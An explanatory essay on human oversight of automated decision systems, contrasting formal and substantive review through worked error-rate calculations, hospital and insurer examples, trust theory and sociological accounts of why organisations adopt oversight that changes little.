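# Formal and Substantive Oversight of AI, and When Oversight Justifies Trust

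## What oversight of AI is, and what it is supposed to assure

Human oversight of AI means watching an AI system in use and stepping in when its output is wrong or likely to do harm. Hospitals, banks, employers and welfare agencies now use software to make decisions about people, or to recommend decisions that a staff member then signs. A signed recommendation also counts as an automated decision if the staff member relies largely on the software. When asked why anyone should trust the results, these organisations tend to point to a reviewer, a committee, a policy or an audit.

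The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg listed risk mitigation, trustworthiness, human autonomy and accountability among the aims of oversight at a 2025 seminar, which Langer, Dachselt and colleagues summarise in *Challenges of Human Oversight*. Reducing harm usually comes first. It is the aim in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which Langer, Lazar and Baum quote. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls oversight effective to the extent that harms from the system become less likely and less severe.

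### Two hospitals

*Human oversight of AI*, an In-Mind article by Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Johann Laux, describes two imaginary hospitals in one town. Both are short of staff and use an AI tool called DocBot to draft treatment plans. AutoMedica has automated the whole step and uses DocBot's plans unchanged, while doctors at BetterTogether review the plans and may change them. The comparison raises the question of which hospital deserves more trust.

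Many people will pick BetterTogether. Laux said in a University of Oxford podcast (2026) that people tend to trust an AI system more once they hear that a human is in the loop. Whether they are right to trust it more here depends on facts about the doctors that the story leaves out.

The article illustrates why with a hypothetical case in which DocBot gets 90% of cases right and the doctors, working alone, get 80% right. How often will those doctors be able to tell DocBot's correct answers from its incorrect ones?

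Out of every 1,000 patients, AutoMedica treats 900 correctly and 100 wrongly. BetterTogether's results depend on the catch rate, *c*, which is the share of DocBot's wrong plans that the doctors override, and the false-override rate, *f*, which is the share of its correct plans that they override. If overriding a wrong plan always replaces it with a correct one, and overriding a correct plan always replaces it with a wrong one, the doctors rescue 100*c* patients and harm 900*f*. BetterTogether is therefore more accurate than AutoMedica only if *c* is more than nine times *f*. Doctors who override 45% of the wrong plans and 5% of the correct ones rescue 45 patients and harm 45 others, so accuracy stays at 90%. Doctors who ignore DocBot and always use their own judgement lower accuracy to 80%.

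For a system with accuracy *a*, the condition is (1 − *a*)*c* > *af*, which becomes harder to meet as the system improves. At 99% accuracy, *c* has to exceed 99 times *f*. This calculation is rough. It overstates the benefit of review because a doctor who spots a bad plan may not find a good one, and it overstates the harm because a doctor may replace one acceptable plan with another without harming the patient. But it shows that knowing a doctor checks every plan is not enough to tell whether patients do better, worse or the same.

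Hospitals do not usually post their catch rates, so a patient would have to ask about the conditions that produce them. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that an effective overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, and intentions that fit the role. The seminar report by Langer and colleagues adds self-control. For BetterTogether, the patient would ask whether a doctor can change a plan without first persuading a manager, and whether she sees the patient's scans and history or only DocBot's summary. The patient would also ask whether she is looking for mistakes or trying to clear a queue, and whether, at the end of a double shift, she can still act on what she notices.

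### Who watches whom

In case-level oversight, a person reviews a system's individual outputs while it is in use and can change them. BetterTogether's doctors oversee DocBot this way, one patient at a time.

Some failures can't be seen in a single case. A model's accuracy may decline slowly as its patients change, or it may undertreat one group by a margin that looks reasonable in each treatment plan. Someone has to look across hundreds of cases to detect these failures, and someone also has to check how doctors review the model's output. These checks are part of organisational oversight, which consists of the policies, roles, committees, internal audits and reporting lines by which an organisation governs its AI systems. Gaube and colleagues outline how this might work in a radiology department. A senior radiologist audits diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer tracks the system's performance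 over time. A governance committee can restrict the tool to certain patient groups. The clinical lead can suspend it and report the fault to the vendor, and a compliance officer can use patients' reports to demand retraining.

Outside auditors and regulators oversee the hospital. They may test the system themselves or investigate a complaint, but much of what they know about daily practice comes from the hospital's own documents.

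Each level of oversight depends on the level below it for information. A regulator reads the committee's minutes, and the committee reads a summary of the doctors' overrides. If the doctors sign everything unread, the summary will show very few overrides, just as it would if DocBot were excellent. Adding a level helps only if the people on it can get information that does not come through the people they are watching.

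### Form and substance

Formal oversight is oversight identified by its visible parts, such as a named reviewer, a policy or a signed audit, regardless of their effect. Substantive oversight can change decisions, and does so in ways that prevent or correct errors and harms. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, makes a similar distinction in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The EDPS calls involvement "meaningful" only if it improves the quality of decisions, rather than being a procedural formality or a symbolic gesture.

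By definition, substantive oversight requires a reviewer to have real power over decisions and to override them with better than random accuracy. A reviewer who overrides often but no better than at random meets only the first requirement.

It is easy to produce a complete record of review without any meaningful review. In 2023, for example, the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported on an algorithm at the American health insurer Cigna that compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures Cigna accepted for it. When the two did not match, the claim went to one of the company's doctors for denial. Each denial carried a doctor's electronic signature, but former employees said doctors signed in batches without opening the patient's file, and one said it took ten seconds to sign fifty. Internal records showed more than 300,000 denials over two months of 2022, at an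 average of 1.2 seconds each. The doctors also received a monthly scorecard of how many such cases they had cleared.

Cigna called the account "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it denied no one care because the reviews came after treatment. A judge gave the company a partial win in the litigation that followed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

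The timings also don't show how many of the denials were wrong. Some, perhaps most, may have been correct under the terms of the plan. But if the records are accurate, 1.2 seconds was too short for anyone to have examined the cases. This makes the reviews rubber-stamping, which means approving outputs without an examination that could have led to a different result.

One patient's case shows all three levels at work. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, was denied coverage for a $350 vitamin D test. He appealed, and a different Cigna doctor upheld the denial. He then went to an independent reviewer outside the company, who read his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. The outside review worked, but only seven months after the test, and van Terheyden was unusually persistent. Cigna itself estimated that only 5% of people would appeal such a denial.

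A committee, like a signature, can exist without providing real oversight. When Ofqual, the exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Written logs can fail in the same way. Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that plant managers made operators log readings to force them to pay attention, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

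Oversight can also work without being formally recorded. A nurse at AutoMedica might think a dose looks high for a frail patient, ring the pharmacy and prevent an error, even though the hospital has no human oversight on paper. Members of the public do something similar on a larger scale. The computer scientist Motahhare Eslami, whose talk Langer and colleagues summarise, has studied users who investigate and document the failures of algorithms on the platforms they use. She finds that this "everyday oversight" reveals harms that formal expert audits often miss. However, users usually cannot fix the faults they expose unless somebody at the company acts.

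Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, draw a related distinction between apparent and actual human involvement. A clerk at a licensing office seems open to persuasion but has no authority to bend any rule. Owners of Amazon's Alexa thought the device was fully automatic, while Amazon's staff were listening to recordings to improve it. Such human work may well make a product better, but because it is hidden, the people affected cannot judge it, object to it or ask for more of it.

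Formal oversight has some value. If a safeguard depends on one nurse making a phone call, the hospital loses it when she changes jobs, without ever having known it existed. A named role with a record attached can outlast the person in it, and it gives outsiders something to inspect. But outsiders can't tell from the record alone whether the oversight works.

### Reliability, improvement and grounds for belief

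People arguing about oversight often conflate three questions: whether the system is reliable, whether oversight makes it more reliable, and whether people have grounds to believe that it does.

The answers can differ within one hospital. To learn whether DocBot is reliable, someone has to compare its plans with what the patients needed, and AutoMedica might do very well by that measure with no overseer. To learn whether the doctors help, someone has to compare BetterTogether with the same system without its doctors. BetterTogether could have a high success rate even if its doctors made outcomes worse. For example, 930 of 1,000 patients might have good outcomes there when 940 would have had them with DocBot alone.

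Grounds for belief are different again, because they depend on what a person can know. Suppose BetterTogether's doctors are very good and raise the number of correct plans from 900 to 950. A patient who knows only that a doctor signs each plan has the same evidence she would have at a hospital where doctors sign without reading, so if she trusts BetterTogether, she is right only by luck. Trust in something is justified when it rests on good evidence that the thing is trustworthy, meaning that it reliably does what people rely on it to do, in the respect that matters to them.

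Patients may hope for more than accuracy from the doctor. They may assume she can explain DocBot's reasoning or change the plan if they object, but the In-Mind article points out that she may be able to do neither. Her presence can then raise trust in DocBot without improving anything.

Confusing the questions can even make the system worse. The EDPS warns that organisations may skimp on testing because they assume human reviewers will catch any problems. In that case, confidence in the reviewers contributes to errors.

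### Automation bias and Bainbridge's irony

A doctor with time, authority and good intentions may still approve a bad plan because a machine produced it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without looking for contrary evidence, or despite having it. One doctor might not open the blood results because the plan seems complete, while another opens them, sees signs of kidney failure, and approves the dose anyway, presuming that DocBot has allowed for it. The two approvals look identical in a log. Experiments have measured the bias in trained professionals, and time pressure can make it worse. Automation bias differs from rubber-stamping, which needs no psychological explanation because doctors who never open the file have no contrary evidence to neglect. People also make the opposite error and reject correct machine advice.

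Bainbridge identified a deeper difficulty that would remain even if reviewers had no such bias. Writing about process plants and flight decks, she argued that engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to monitor whether it is doing the job well. Where the rules for a decision can be fully specified, the computer applies them faster than a person can and weighs more factors, so the operator cannot check each step as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the engineers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear whose judgement should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task."

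She added that the arrangement gets worse over time. When almost nothing happens on a display, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on it for more than about half an hour. Skills also fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again on the day she has to take over. The first generation of monitors had once run their plants by hand and relied on that experience, which their successors would lack. Her final irony was therefore that the most successful automated systems, those that rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

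Medicine is now close to the situation she described. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases, while generalist physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. A generalist who checked such a system by making each diagnosis herself, and trusted her own answer over the system's, would do far more harm than good.

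However, the comparison tested doctors against the machine and did not have them review its work. Recognising a bad diagnosis may be easier than arriving at a good one. A doctor may also have information the system lacks, for instance that the patient has stopped taking a drug still listed in his record. Bainbridge's argument is strongest where the reviewer has the same information as the machine but uses it less well, and much weaker where she has information of her own.

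There are several kinds of evidence about how much reviewers achieve in practice. In experiments, reviewers check outputs that the researchers know are wrong, and the researchers count how many they miss, though volunteers don't face the pressure of a backlog or a manager. Records from deployed systems show how often officials overrule the software, but seldom whether they were right to. Inquiries into single organisations can draw on internal emails and sworn testimony, but they usually begin after a disaster, so they are a poor guide to how common the failures are. Field studies of firms and of mandatory audits can show whether companies follow their own policies, and less often whether anyone is better off as a result. Survey experiments vary what people are told about oversight and measure how much they then trust the system, but they don't measure whether the system deserves that trust.

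## When oversight gives a reason to trust a decision

Knowing what that evidence would have to show makes it easier to weigh. Suppose a patient learns that a doctor checked her treatment plan. What else must be true for this to give her a reason to trust the plan?

### Placing trust well

In her 2009 lecture *Trust, Trustworthiness and Audit*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that public debate focuses on how much people trust and neglects whether they trust the right people. Trust benefits the person who gives it only if the other party deserves it. Professional investors wrongly trusted Bernard Madoff with billions and lost the money. Some parents wrongly distrusted the MMR vaccine and left their children exposed to measles.

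O'Neill thinks an audit should affect trust only because a good audit helps to show who is trustworthy. Opinion polls can't do this. She cites a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. The poll recorded attitudes to doctors in general, but a patient has to judge a particular doctor doing a particular job, and needs evidence of that doctor's honesty, reliability, competence and motivation. People learn these things about a neighbour or a newsagent by dealing with them repeatedly. They can't do this with a hospital or an insurer, so they need indirect evidence, which systems of accountability are meant to supply.

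Such systems should give professionals an incentive to perform well and give outsiders evidence they can use, but O'Neill points out that doing one does not guarantee the other. A signed medical consent form, for example, protects the doctor from liability, but often the patient could not follow what she was signing. The doctor may well be trustworthy, but the form gives the patient no way of telling. Simpler evidence may rest on questionable assumptions. School league tables are easy to read because they treat a given grade as equally hard to get in every subject, which many people doubt.

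In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) turn a similar idea into a test. On their definition, a person trusts an AI system if she believes it will keep to some "contract", such as diagnosing accurately or not discriminating by race, and accepts that she will be vulnerable if it doesn't. Her trust is warranted if it is caused by the system's ability to keep the contract. Researchers could measure how much people trust the system, make the system better or worse, and measure trust again. If trust stays the same, something else was causing it, such as an attractive interface. Better interfaces can go with better models, since well-funded companies may build both, but a user who trusts a system because of its interface would still trust it if the model's accuracy collapsed.

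The same test applies to reviewers. Suppose BetterTogether's doctors stop reading DocBot's plans but continue to sign them. A patient who relies on the signature will trust the hospital as much as before. By this test, her trust was unwarranted even while the doctors were reading the plans. If she had relied on regular figures for how many of DocBot's errors the doctors corrected, she would have seen the change.

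Jacovi and colleagues describe two ways to arrive at warranted trust. A person may understand how the system reasons and find that it reasons as she thinks it should, or she may rely on evidence of how well it works: an expert's opinion, its record in use, or its performance on test cases. Most patients can't follow a medical AI's reasoning, so they have to rely on the second kind of evidence, which is only as good as the evaluation behind it. Ideally, only a system that can do what it is trusted to do would pass the evaluation. Human review is also an evaluation, with a signature as the pass, and the signature is more informative the more likely the reviewer was to reject a bad plan.

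Alvin Goldman, who gave the best-known version of reliabilism, held instead that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't show that it does. By analogy, people should trust decisions that come from a process that is usually right. In *On Behalf of a Bi-Level Account of Trust*, Carter develops a related view, following the philosopher Ernest Sosa in treating trust as a performance with an aim, like an archer's shot. On Sosa's model, a performance is "apt" if it succeeds because of the performer's competence, so a patient who picks the right hospital by luck has not trusted aptly.

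Reliabilism suits ordinary life, where nobody has time to investigate every institution. Its difficulty is deciding how to describe the process, which philosophers call the generality problem. If the internal records were right, the Cigna denials came from both "review by a doctor" and "batch approval at about a second per case", and these two kinds of process could have very different error rates. An organisation will naturally advertise the more flattering description. The patient also has a process, perhaps a habit of trusting any hospital where a doctor signs the plans, and how often that habit serves her well depends on how carefully doctors usually review what they sign.

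### Reading the cues

Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, model how people make this inference. They distinguish a system's actual trustworthiness, which nobody can observe directly, from the trustworthiness a person perceives. People form this perception from cues, such as an accuracy figure in the manual, a company logo or a colleague's recommendation. People judge accurately if relevant cues are available and they notice them and give them the right weight.

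The hospital has every reason to advertise that a doctor reviews every plan, so this cue is easy to find. But it is not very relevant to whether a plan deserves trust, and the doctors' catch rate, which is highly relevant, is seldom available.

Reviewers' signatures, certificates and managers' endorsements are what Schlicker and colleagues call secondary cues, meaning cues that come from another person's assessment of the system. They spare people from assessing the system from scratch, but they reflect the standards of whoever produced them. A manager, for example, may consider a system trustworthy because it cuts costs. Even an honest assessment can mislead people whose situation differs from the average. Schlicker and colleagues imagine a skin cancer classifier that is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% accurate on dark skin. If two patients both want 90% accuracy, one with light skin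 should consider the classifier trustworthy and one with dark skin should not.

The model shows where people's inferences can go wrong, but not how often they do. There is some evidence that secondary cues matter. When Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues used the model to study people's views of a medical AI system, they found that third parties' involvement in developing and testing AI had a crucial influence on how trustworthy people judged it to be.

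### When review reduces errors

Suppose the patient cares only about getting a correct decision. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the reviewer's catch rate and *f* her false-override rate, and assume that every override reverses the result. Two kinds of error remain after review. The reviewer lets through some of the system's errors, which make up *e*(1 − *c*) of all cases, and she spoils some of its correct outputs, which make up (1 − *e*)*f*. So:

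error rate after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

This is lower than *e* only if *c*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*, which is the condition from the previous section restated in terms of error rates.

Suppose there are two reviewers. The weaker one overrides 30% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones. The stronger one overrides 80% of wrong outputs and 2% of correct ones.

| System's error rate | *c*/*f* must exceed | Error rate after weaker reviewer (*c*/*f* = 6) | Error rate after stronger reviewer (*c*/*f* = 40) |
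|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 11.5% | 3.8% |
| 2% | 49 | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The weaker reviewer has some skill, since she is six times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one, but she still makes a system with a 10% error rate worse. The stronger reviewer removes more than half of that system's errors, but she too makes results worse once the error rate falls to 2%. If a hospital upgrades its software, a reviewer who used to reduce errors could therefore start adding more than she removes, even though she works the same way as before.

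In other words, review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. With a 10% error rate and 1,000 cases, the weaker reviewer makes 75 overrides, 30 of them right, and the stronger reviewer makes 98, 80 of them right. Someone who saw only the number of overrides could hardly tell the two reviewers apart. Someone who followed up a sample of overridden cases could do so easily, provided that the correct decision eventually became known. That often happens in medicine but often doesn't in hiring, because nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have performed.

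An outsider, such as a patient, may know only that someone reviews the decisions. Suppose the system's error rate is 10%, and the reviewer is the stronger one with probability *p* and the weaker one otherwise. The expected error rate after review is then (11.5 − 7.7*p*)%, which is below 10% only if *p* is greater than about 19.5%. If *p* is only slightly above that, the patient can expect almost no benefit from review. If the system's error rate is 2%, both reviewers increase it, so review does not help at any value of *p*.

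These calculations treat all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. Gaube and colleagues give the example of an AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Suppose such a tool misses 100 bleeds in 1,000 scans and makes no other errors. Suppose also that a mistaken override leads only to a needless follow-up, which counts as one unit of harm, and that a missed bleed counts as ten. Without review, the harm is 1,000 units. The weaker reviewer leaves 70 missed bleeds and adds 45 needless follow-ups, which raises the number of errors from 100 to 115 but lowers the harm to 745 units.

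Which cases the reviewer sees also matters. Sterz and colleagues discuss systems that select outputs for review, including conformal prediction. In conformal prediction, the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. If the set contains only one answer, the decision goes ahead automatically, and if it contains several, a person chooses among them.

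Reviewing only selected cases can leave fewer errors than reviewing all of them. Suppose a system makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases and flags 100 cases as doubtful, including 15 of the errors. If the stronger reviewer checks only the flagged cases, she catches 12 errors and introduces about 2, so the total falls from 20 to about 10. If she checks all 1,000 cases, the total rises to about 24. Selection helps here because errors are much more common among the flagged cases. It fails if the system is confident when it is wrong.

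### What an overseer needs

Catch rates and false-override rates measure the results of oversight. Sterz and colleagues ask what a person needs to achieve good results, and propose that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets the four conditions from the previous section. The table gives their definitions, and its last column lists what an outsider might look at to check each condition.

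| Condition | What it means | What an outsider might check |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can make a real difference to the system or its effects | Whether past overrides took effect |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation, including what would reduce the risk | What her screen shows, and how long she has per case |
| Self-control | She can choose any available course of action and carry it out | Length of shifts, and how monotonous the work is |
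| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce risks, while giving other interests due weight | Targets, bonuses and conflicting duties |

Requiring causal power rules out what the paper calls pseudo-options, such as pressing a stop button that doesn't work or raising objections that the organisation ignores by default. An overseer can lack self-control through no fault of her own, for example when watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. An overseer can also have power, knowledge and self-control and still use them badly, as in the paper's example of a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the system when it ranks people of colour highly.

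Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for what happens. They summarise their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting.

Whether the conditions are sufficient depends on what counts as knowing enough. If it means having the patient's file, proper training and time to think, they are not sufficient. The stronger reviewer could have all of these, along with authority and good intentions, and would still add errors to a system that was wrong only 2% of the time. If knowing enough instead means being able to tell the system's errors from its correct outputs well enough to reduce risk, the conditions probably are sufficient, but only because this definition includes most of the result. Someone would also have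 to measure a reviewer's performance to find out whether she meets it.

The conditions are more useful for detecting bad oversight than for confirming good oversight. An outsider can't see what a doctor knows or intends, but she may be able to find out that the doctor has two seconds per case, or that management has never let an override stand. One missing condition is enough to undermine the review. Evidence that a condition is present is harder to interpret, partly because the same measure can help in one way and hurt in another. A reviewer who has to explain her decisions may pay more attention, but if she has to file a report only when she overrides the system, she may let doubtful outputs pass. A manager who must both hire the best candidates and check the hiring software for unfairness may have conflicting duties. Organisations often have their own reasons not to fix such problems.

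Gaube and colleagues build these conditions into a wider framework. They treat oversight as deliberate, so someone has to assign the job and train people for it. They list three forms of effective oversight, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its ability. In error detection, the person spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person and the system together do better than either alone. If doctors working alone are wrong 20% of the time and DocBot is wrong 10% of the time, the stronger reviewer and DocBot achieve synergy, with a combined error rate of 3.8%.

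The framework treats monitoring as signal detection. The overseer gathers signs of trouble until she has enough evidence to act, so the right information has to be available, and she has to notice it and interpret it correctly. This explains why telling reviewers to be more vigilant may backfire. A reviewer who needs less evidence to act will catch more errors but also override more correct outputs. To reduce one kind of mistake without increasing the other, she needs better information or greater skill.

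Gaube and colleagues also sort roles like those in their radiology department into three layers: real-time for individual outputs, systemic for patterns across cases, and compliance for rules and contracts. They provide a template to help organisations plan oversight by recording who monitors what and who can intervene. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two designated overseers might each leave the job to the other. But the trials tested whether the template helps people think through a design, and did not measure whether it reduced harm. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control. A completed template could contribute to that illusion.

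### Planning for overseers to fail

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, assumes that overseers will often fall short, either because they lack the necessary competence or because they have bad incentives. He borrows a solution from democratic theory. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka observed that democracies give people grounds for trust by building distrust into their institutions, through elections, independent courts and the separation of powers. The criminologist John Braithwaite similarly noted that a jury has twelve members partly because any one of them might be corrupt.

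Laux distinguishes first-degree overseers, who can change a decision before the organisation makes it, from second-degree overseers, who correct decisions afterwards through audits, reviews or appeals. He then proposes six principles, aimed mainly at public bodies:

1. Justification: an institution should justify its use of AI and test whether its overseers can do their job.
2. Periodical mandates: auditors should rotate, so that they don't depend on pleasing one client.
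3. Collective decisions: several people should decide together, in case one is biased or corrupt.
4. Limited competence of institutions: no single oversight body should hold all the power, and such bodies should check one another.
5. Justiciability and accountability: people should be able to appeal, and overseers might be liable if they fail through negligence or intent.
6. Transparency: the public should learn how the oversight works and how well overseers perform in tests, in terms a layperson can understand.

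Laux himself judges that the principles do more to correct bad incentives than to supply missing competence. They can also conflict. For example, rotating auditors protects their independence but may remove them just when they have learned how the system works.

The effect of using several reviewers depends on how many must agree before they override the system. Suppose three reviewers, each as accurate as the weaker reviewer, judge every case independently and override the system only when at least two of them want to. They catch about 22% of errors, which is fewer than one such reviewer would catch, but they override fewer than 1% of correct outputs. The error rate falls from 10% to 8.5%, whereas one such reviewer raises it to 11.5%. Laux doubts that two people are enough to make judgements more accurate, but on these numbers a pair lowers the error rate to 9.3% if both must agree before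 they override. If either one can override alone, the error rate rises to 13.7%.

Most of this benefit disappears if the reviewers are not independent. Three doctors who read the same recommendation on the same screen may well make the same mistakes. If all their mistakes are the same, the error rate goes back to 11.5%. Laux himself warns that groups can amplify their members' errors. A hospital could reduce the problem by asking each doctor for her own diagnosis before she sees DocBot's, a safeguard that Sterz and colleagues also discuss.

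The six principles do not guarantee good oversight, and Laux doesn't claim that they do, but they are easier for an outsider to observe than a reviewer's knowledge or intentions. Anyone can find out whether a right of appeal exists or whether auditors rotate. However, an appeal panel, like a signature, can be an empty formality. The proposal that would help outsiders most is to test overseers and publish the results, and Laux wants technical standards to require this. Patients would then know the catch rate, which they currently have to guess.

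Published results would also need scrutiny. The test cases would have to resemble real ones, and reviewers may be more careful when they know some errors are planted. Laux adds that it is easier to agree on what counts as a good result for safety than for fairness. Somebody also has to check the testers. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, accepted that there is no complete answer to who guards the guardians. Laux's approach can work without a complete answer, as long as people with different interests can expose each other's failures.

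### Reasons other than accuracy

Defenders of human review may object that all this misses much of its point. A patient may want someone to listen to her or to answer for the decision, even if the machine is more accurate by itself. The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price made the most thorough list of such purposes in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They identify nine roles that a person may play in an automated process:

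- Corrective: fixing errors and biases, or adapting a decision to unusual circumstances.
- Resilience: taking over, or shutting the system down, in an emergency.
- Justificatory: giving reasons for a decision.
- Dignitary: protecting the dignity of the people affected.
- Accountability: bearing liability or blame.
- Stand-in: showing that someone has done something, or representing human values.
- Friction: slowing the process down.
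- "Warm body": preserving human jobs.
- Interface: helping users deal with the system.

The calculations above concern only the corrective role. A reviewer who makes decisions slightly less accurate might still be worth having for one of the other eight roles, and Jacovi and colleagues' idea of a contract allows for this. A patient could have warranted trust that a doctor will hear her objections without having reason to think that the doctor makes the diagnosis more accurate. She would be mistaken only if she treated evidence for one as evidence for the other. The In-Mind article therefore recommends that organisations decide what a reviewer is for before designing the job.

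Several of these roles require as much of the reviewer as correcting errors does. A doctor who can neither explain DocBot's reasoning nor change its plans can't give the patient a real justification or a real chance to object. Accountability also requires a reviewer with real control. If Sterz and colleagues are right about moral responsibility, a reviewer who lacks power, knowledge or self-control can't fairly be blamed. Gaube and colleagues warn that such reviewers may become scapegoats for the designers and organisations that caused the harm. By contrast, a person can preserve a job, or make it look as if someone has acted, without examining a single case.

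Dignity is harder to assess. Some people feel that a machine should never make the final decision about a person's medical treatment or prison sentence, however accurate it is. On this view, respect requires another human being to consider the case, and a doctor who signs plans in batches doesn't do that. Others might reply that it is more respectful to give a patient the decision most likely to be right and to tell her honestly how the hospital made it. Error rates can't settle this disagreement, but a hospital can use them to estimate how many errors each choice would lead to. With a 10% error rate, the weaker reviewer adds 15 errors for every 1,000 patients, and a hospital that employs this reviewer for the sake of dignity should be willing to defend those extra errors.

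A hospital might avoid much of that problem by letting DocBot's plans stand by default and having a doctor reconsider any plan that a patient disputes. Patients who wanted a hearing would get one, and the doctor would not interfere with hundreds of correct plans that nobody had questioned. Even the weaker reviewer reduces errors if the system is wrong in more than about 14% of the cases she sees, and it could well be wrong that often in disputed cases. But this works only for patients who realise that something may be wrong and have the energy to object. Cigna, as noted earlier, expected only 5% of people to appeal.

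## Why organisations adopt oversight that changes little

Few patients appeal, and fewer still can find out how well a hospital's reviewers perform, so a hospital can win patients' confidence without paying for careful review. Sociologists have studied similar behaviour in schools, companies and public agencies since the 1970s, and they offer four main explanations: organisations want to look legitimate; auditors check paperwork because they can't check the work itself; employers respond to vague laws by setting up visible structures; and some policies fail even when everyone follows them.

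To help tell these explanations apart, suppose a hospital called BetterTogether sets up an AI ethics committee of doctors, nurses, a lawyer and a patient representative. The committee meets every month, reads a file on each new AI tool and records its opinion in the minutes. Only the chief executive can stop a launch. In two years the committee reviews 50 tools and objects to five, but the hospital launches all 50.

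### Legitimacy and buffering

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) tried to explain why organisations have so much formal structure, meaning official departments, policies and procedures. Researchers had kept finding that staff broke the rules, decisions went unimplemented, and inspections were too vague to coordinate anything. These findings conflicted with the usual theory that formal structure helps managers to coordinate complex work.

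Meyer and Rowan argued that structure makes an organisation look legitimate. Over time, laws, professional training and public opinion turn certain arrangements into the accepted way to pursue a goal, such as a safety department for safety or a personnel office for fair hiring. They call these shared beliefs "myths", which may be true but which people accept without checking. An organisation that adopts the accepted arrangement finds it easier to attract loans, staff and public money, while one that doesn't looks negligent. For example, a company may commission econometric forecasts to reassure investors, even though nobody reads or believes them. If the company's plan fails, the managers can still show that they followed a prudent procedure.

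The accepted arrangement often fits the daily work badly, because general rules don't suit unusual cases and rules from different sources conflict. Enforcing every rule would harm the work, and inspecting it closely would create a public record of how far it departed from the rules. So managers loosen the connection between structure and work, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. They leave the work to professionals, keep goals vague and avoid collecting data on results. Meyer and Rowan write that hospitals "treat, not cure, patients" and try to ignore information on cure rates. Accrediting agencies, trustees and governments go along with this by taking credentials at face value.

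On this account, BetterTogether has a committee because respectable hospitals have one, and its committee will look much like theirs. Nobody will record what happened after the five disputed launches, because the record might show that the committee was useless or that the launches were reckless. The staff who build and use the tools will work as they did before.

Decoupling should be most common where outsiders can't judge the product. Meyer and Rowan argue that customers and governments can inspect each car, but nobody can discredit a high school graduate so easily. A hiring tool's mistakes also seldom come to light, whereas a later biopsy may expose the mistakes of a tool that reads scans. If the theory is right, committees that oversee hiring tools should provide less substantive oversight than committees that oversee scan-reading tools.

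The 1977 article is theoretical, ends with hypotheses for others to test, and leaves open whether anyone means to deceive. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, examined that question through 359 interviews inside and outside 17 multinational companies. They found that companies under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where parts of a company responded locally, without coordinating across the firm, the response could be deliberate or emerge without a plan. BetterTogether's record of ignoring its committee is therefore poor evidence of bad faith. The chief executive may have wanted a committee just for show, or nobody may ever have decided what should happen after an objection.

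The people who demand such committees may not be fooled by them either. *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, an article accepted for publication in 2024, argues that policymakers often promote rituals while silently expecting organisations not to take them too seriously. A regulator who requires a committee but never asks what it has changed may be content for it to change little.

### Checking the paperwork

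In Britain in the 1980s and 1990s, auditing spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power traced this growth to political demands for accountability and control, and argued that people expected more of audits than audits could deliver.

An auditor can't sit in on every lesson or operation, and might not be able to judge one if she did. So she checks the organisation's own controls instead: whether it has a procedure, whether somebody signed the form, whether the records agree. Managers then arrange the work so that it produces these records. The auditor can then give a confident opinion about the controls while still knowing little about the teaching or the surgery.

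Power described two ways auditing can go wrong. Staff may satisfy the auditor and otherwise ignore her, much as the legitimacy theory would predict. Or the audit may "colonise" the work, so that staff come to value whatever an auditor can check. The daily work then changes, possibly for the worse, which the legitimacy theory would not predict.

BetterTogether's committee can't test a tool itself, so it checks whether the tool's file contains a bias assessment, a named owner and a signed data agreement. Developers soon learn what the committee looks for. A tool that performs poorly on frail patients gets a clean opinion because its file is complete, while the committee objects to an accurate tool that is missing a form. If developers fill in forms when they would otherwise have been testing, the committee makes the tools worse and doesn't stop any of them from launching.

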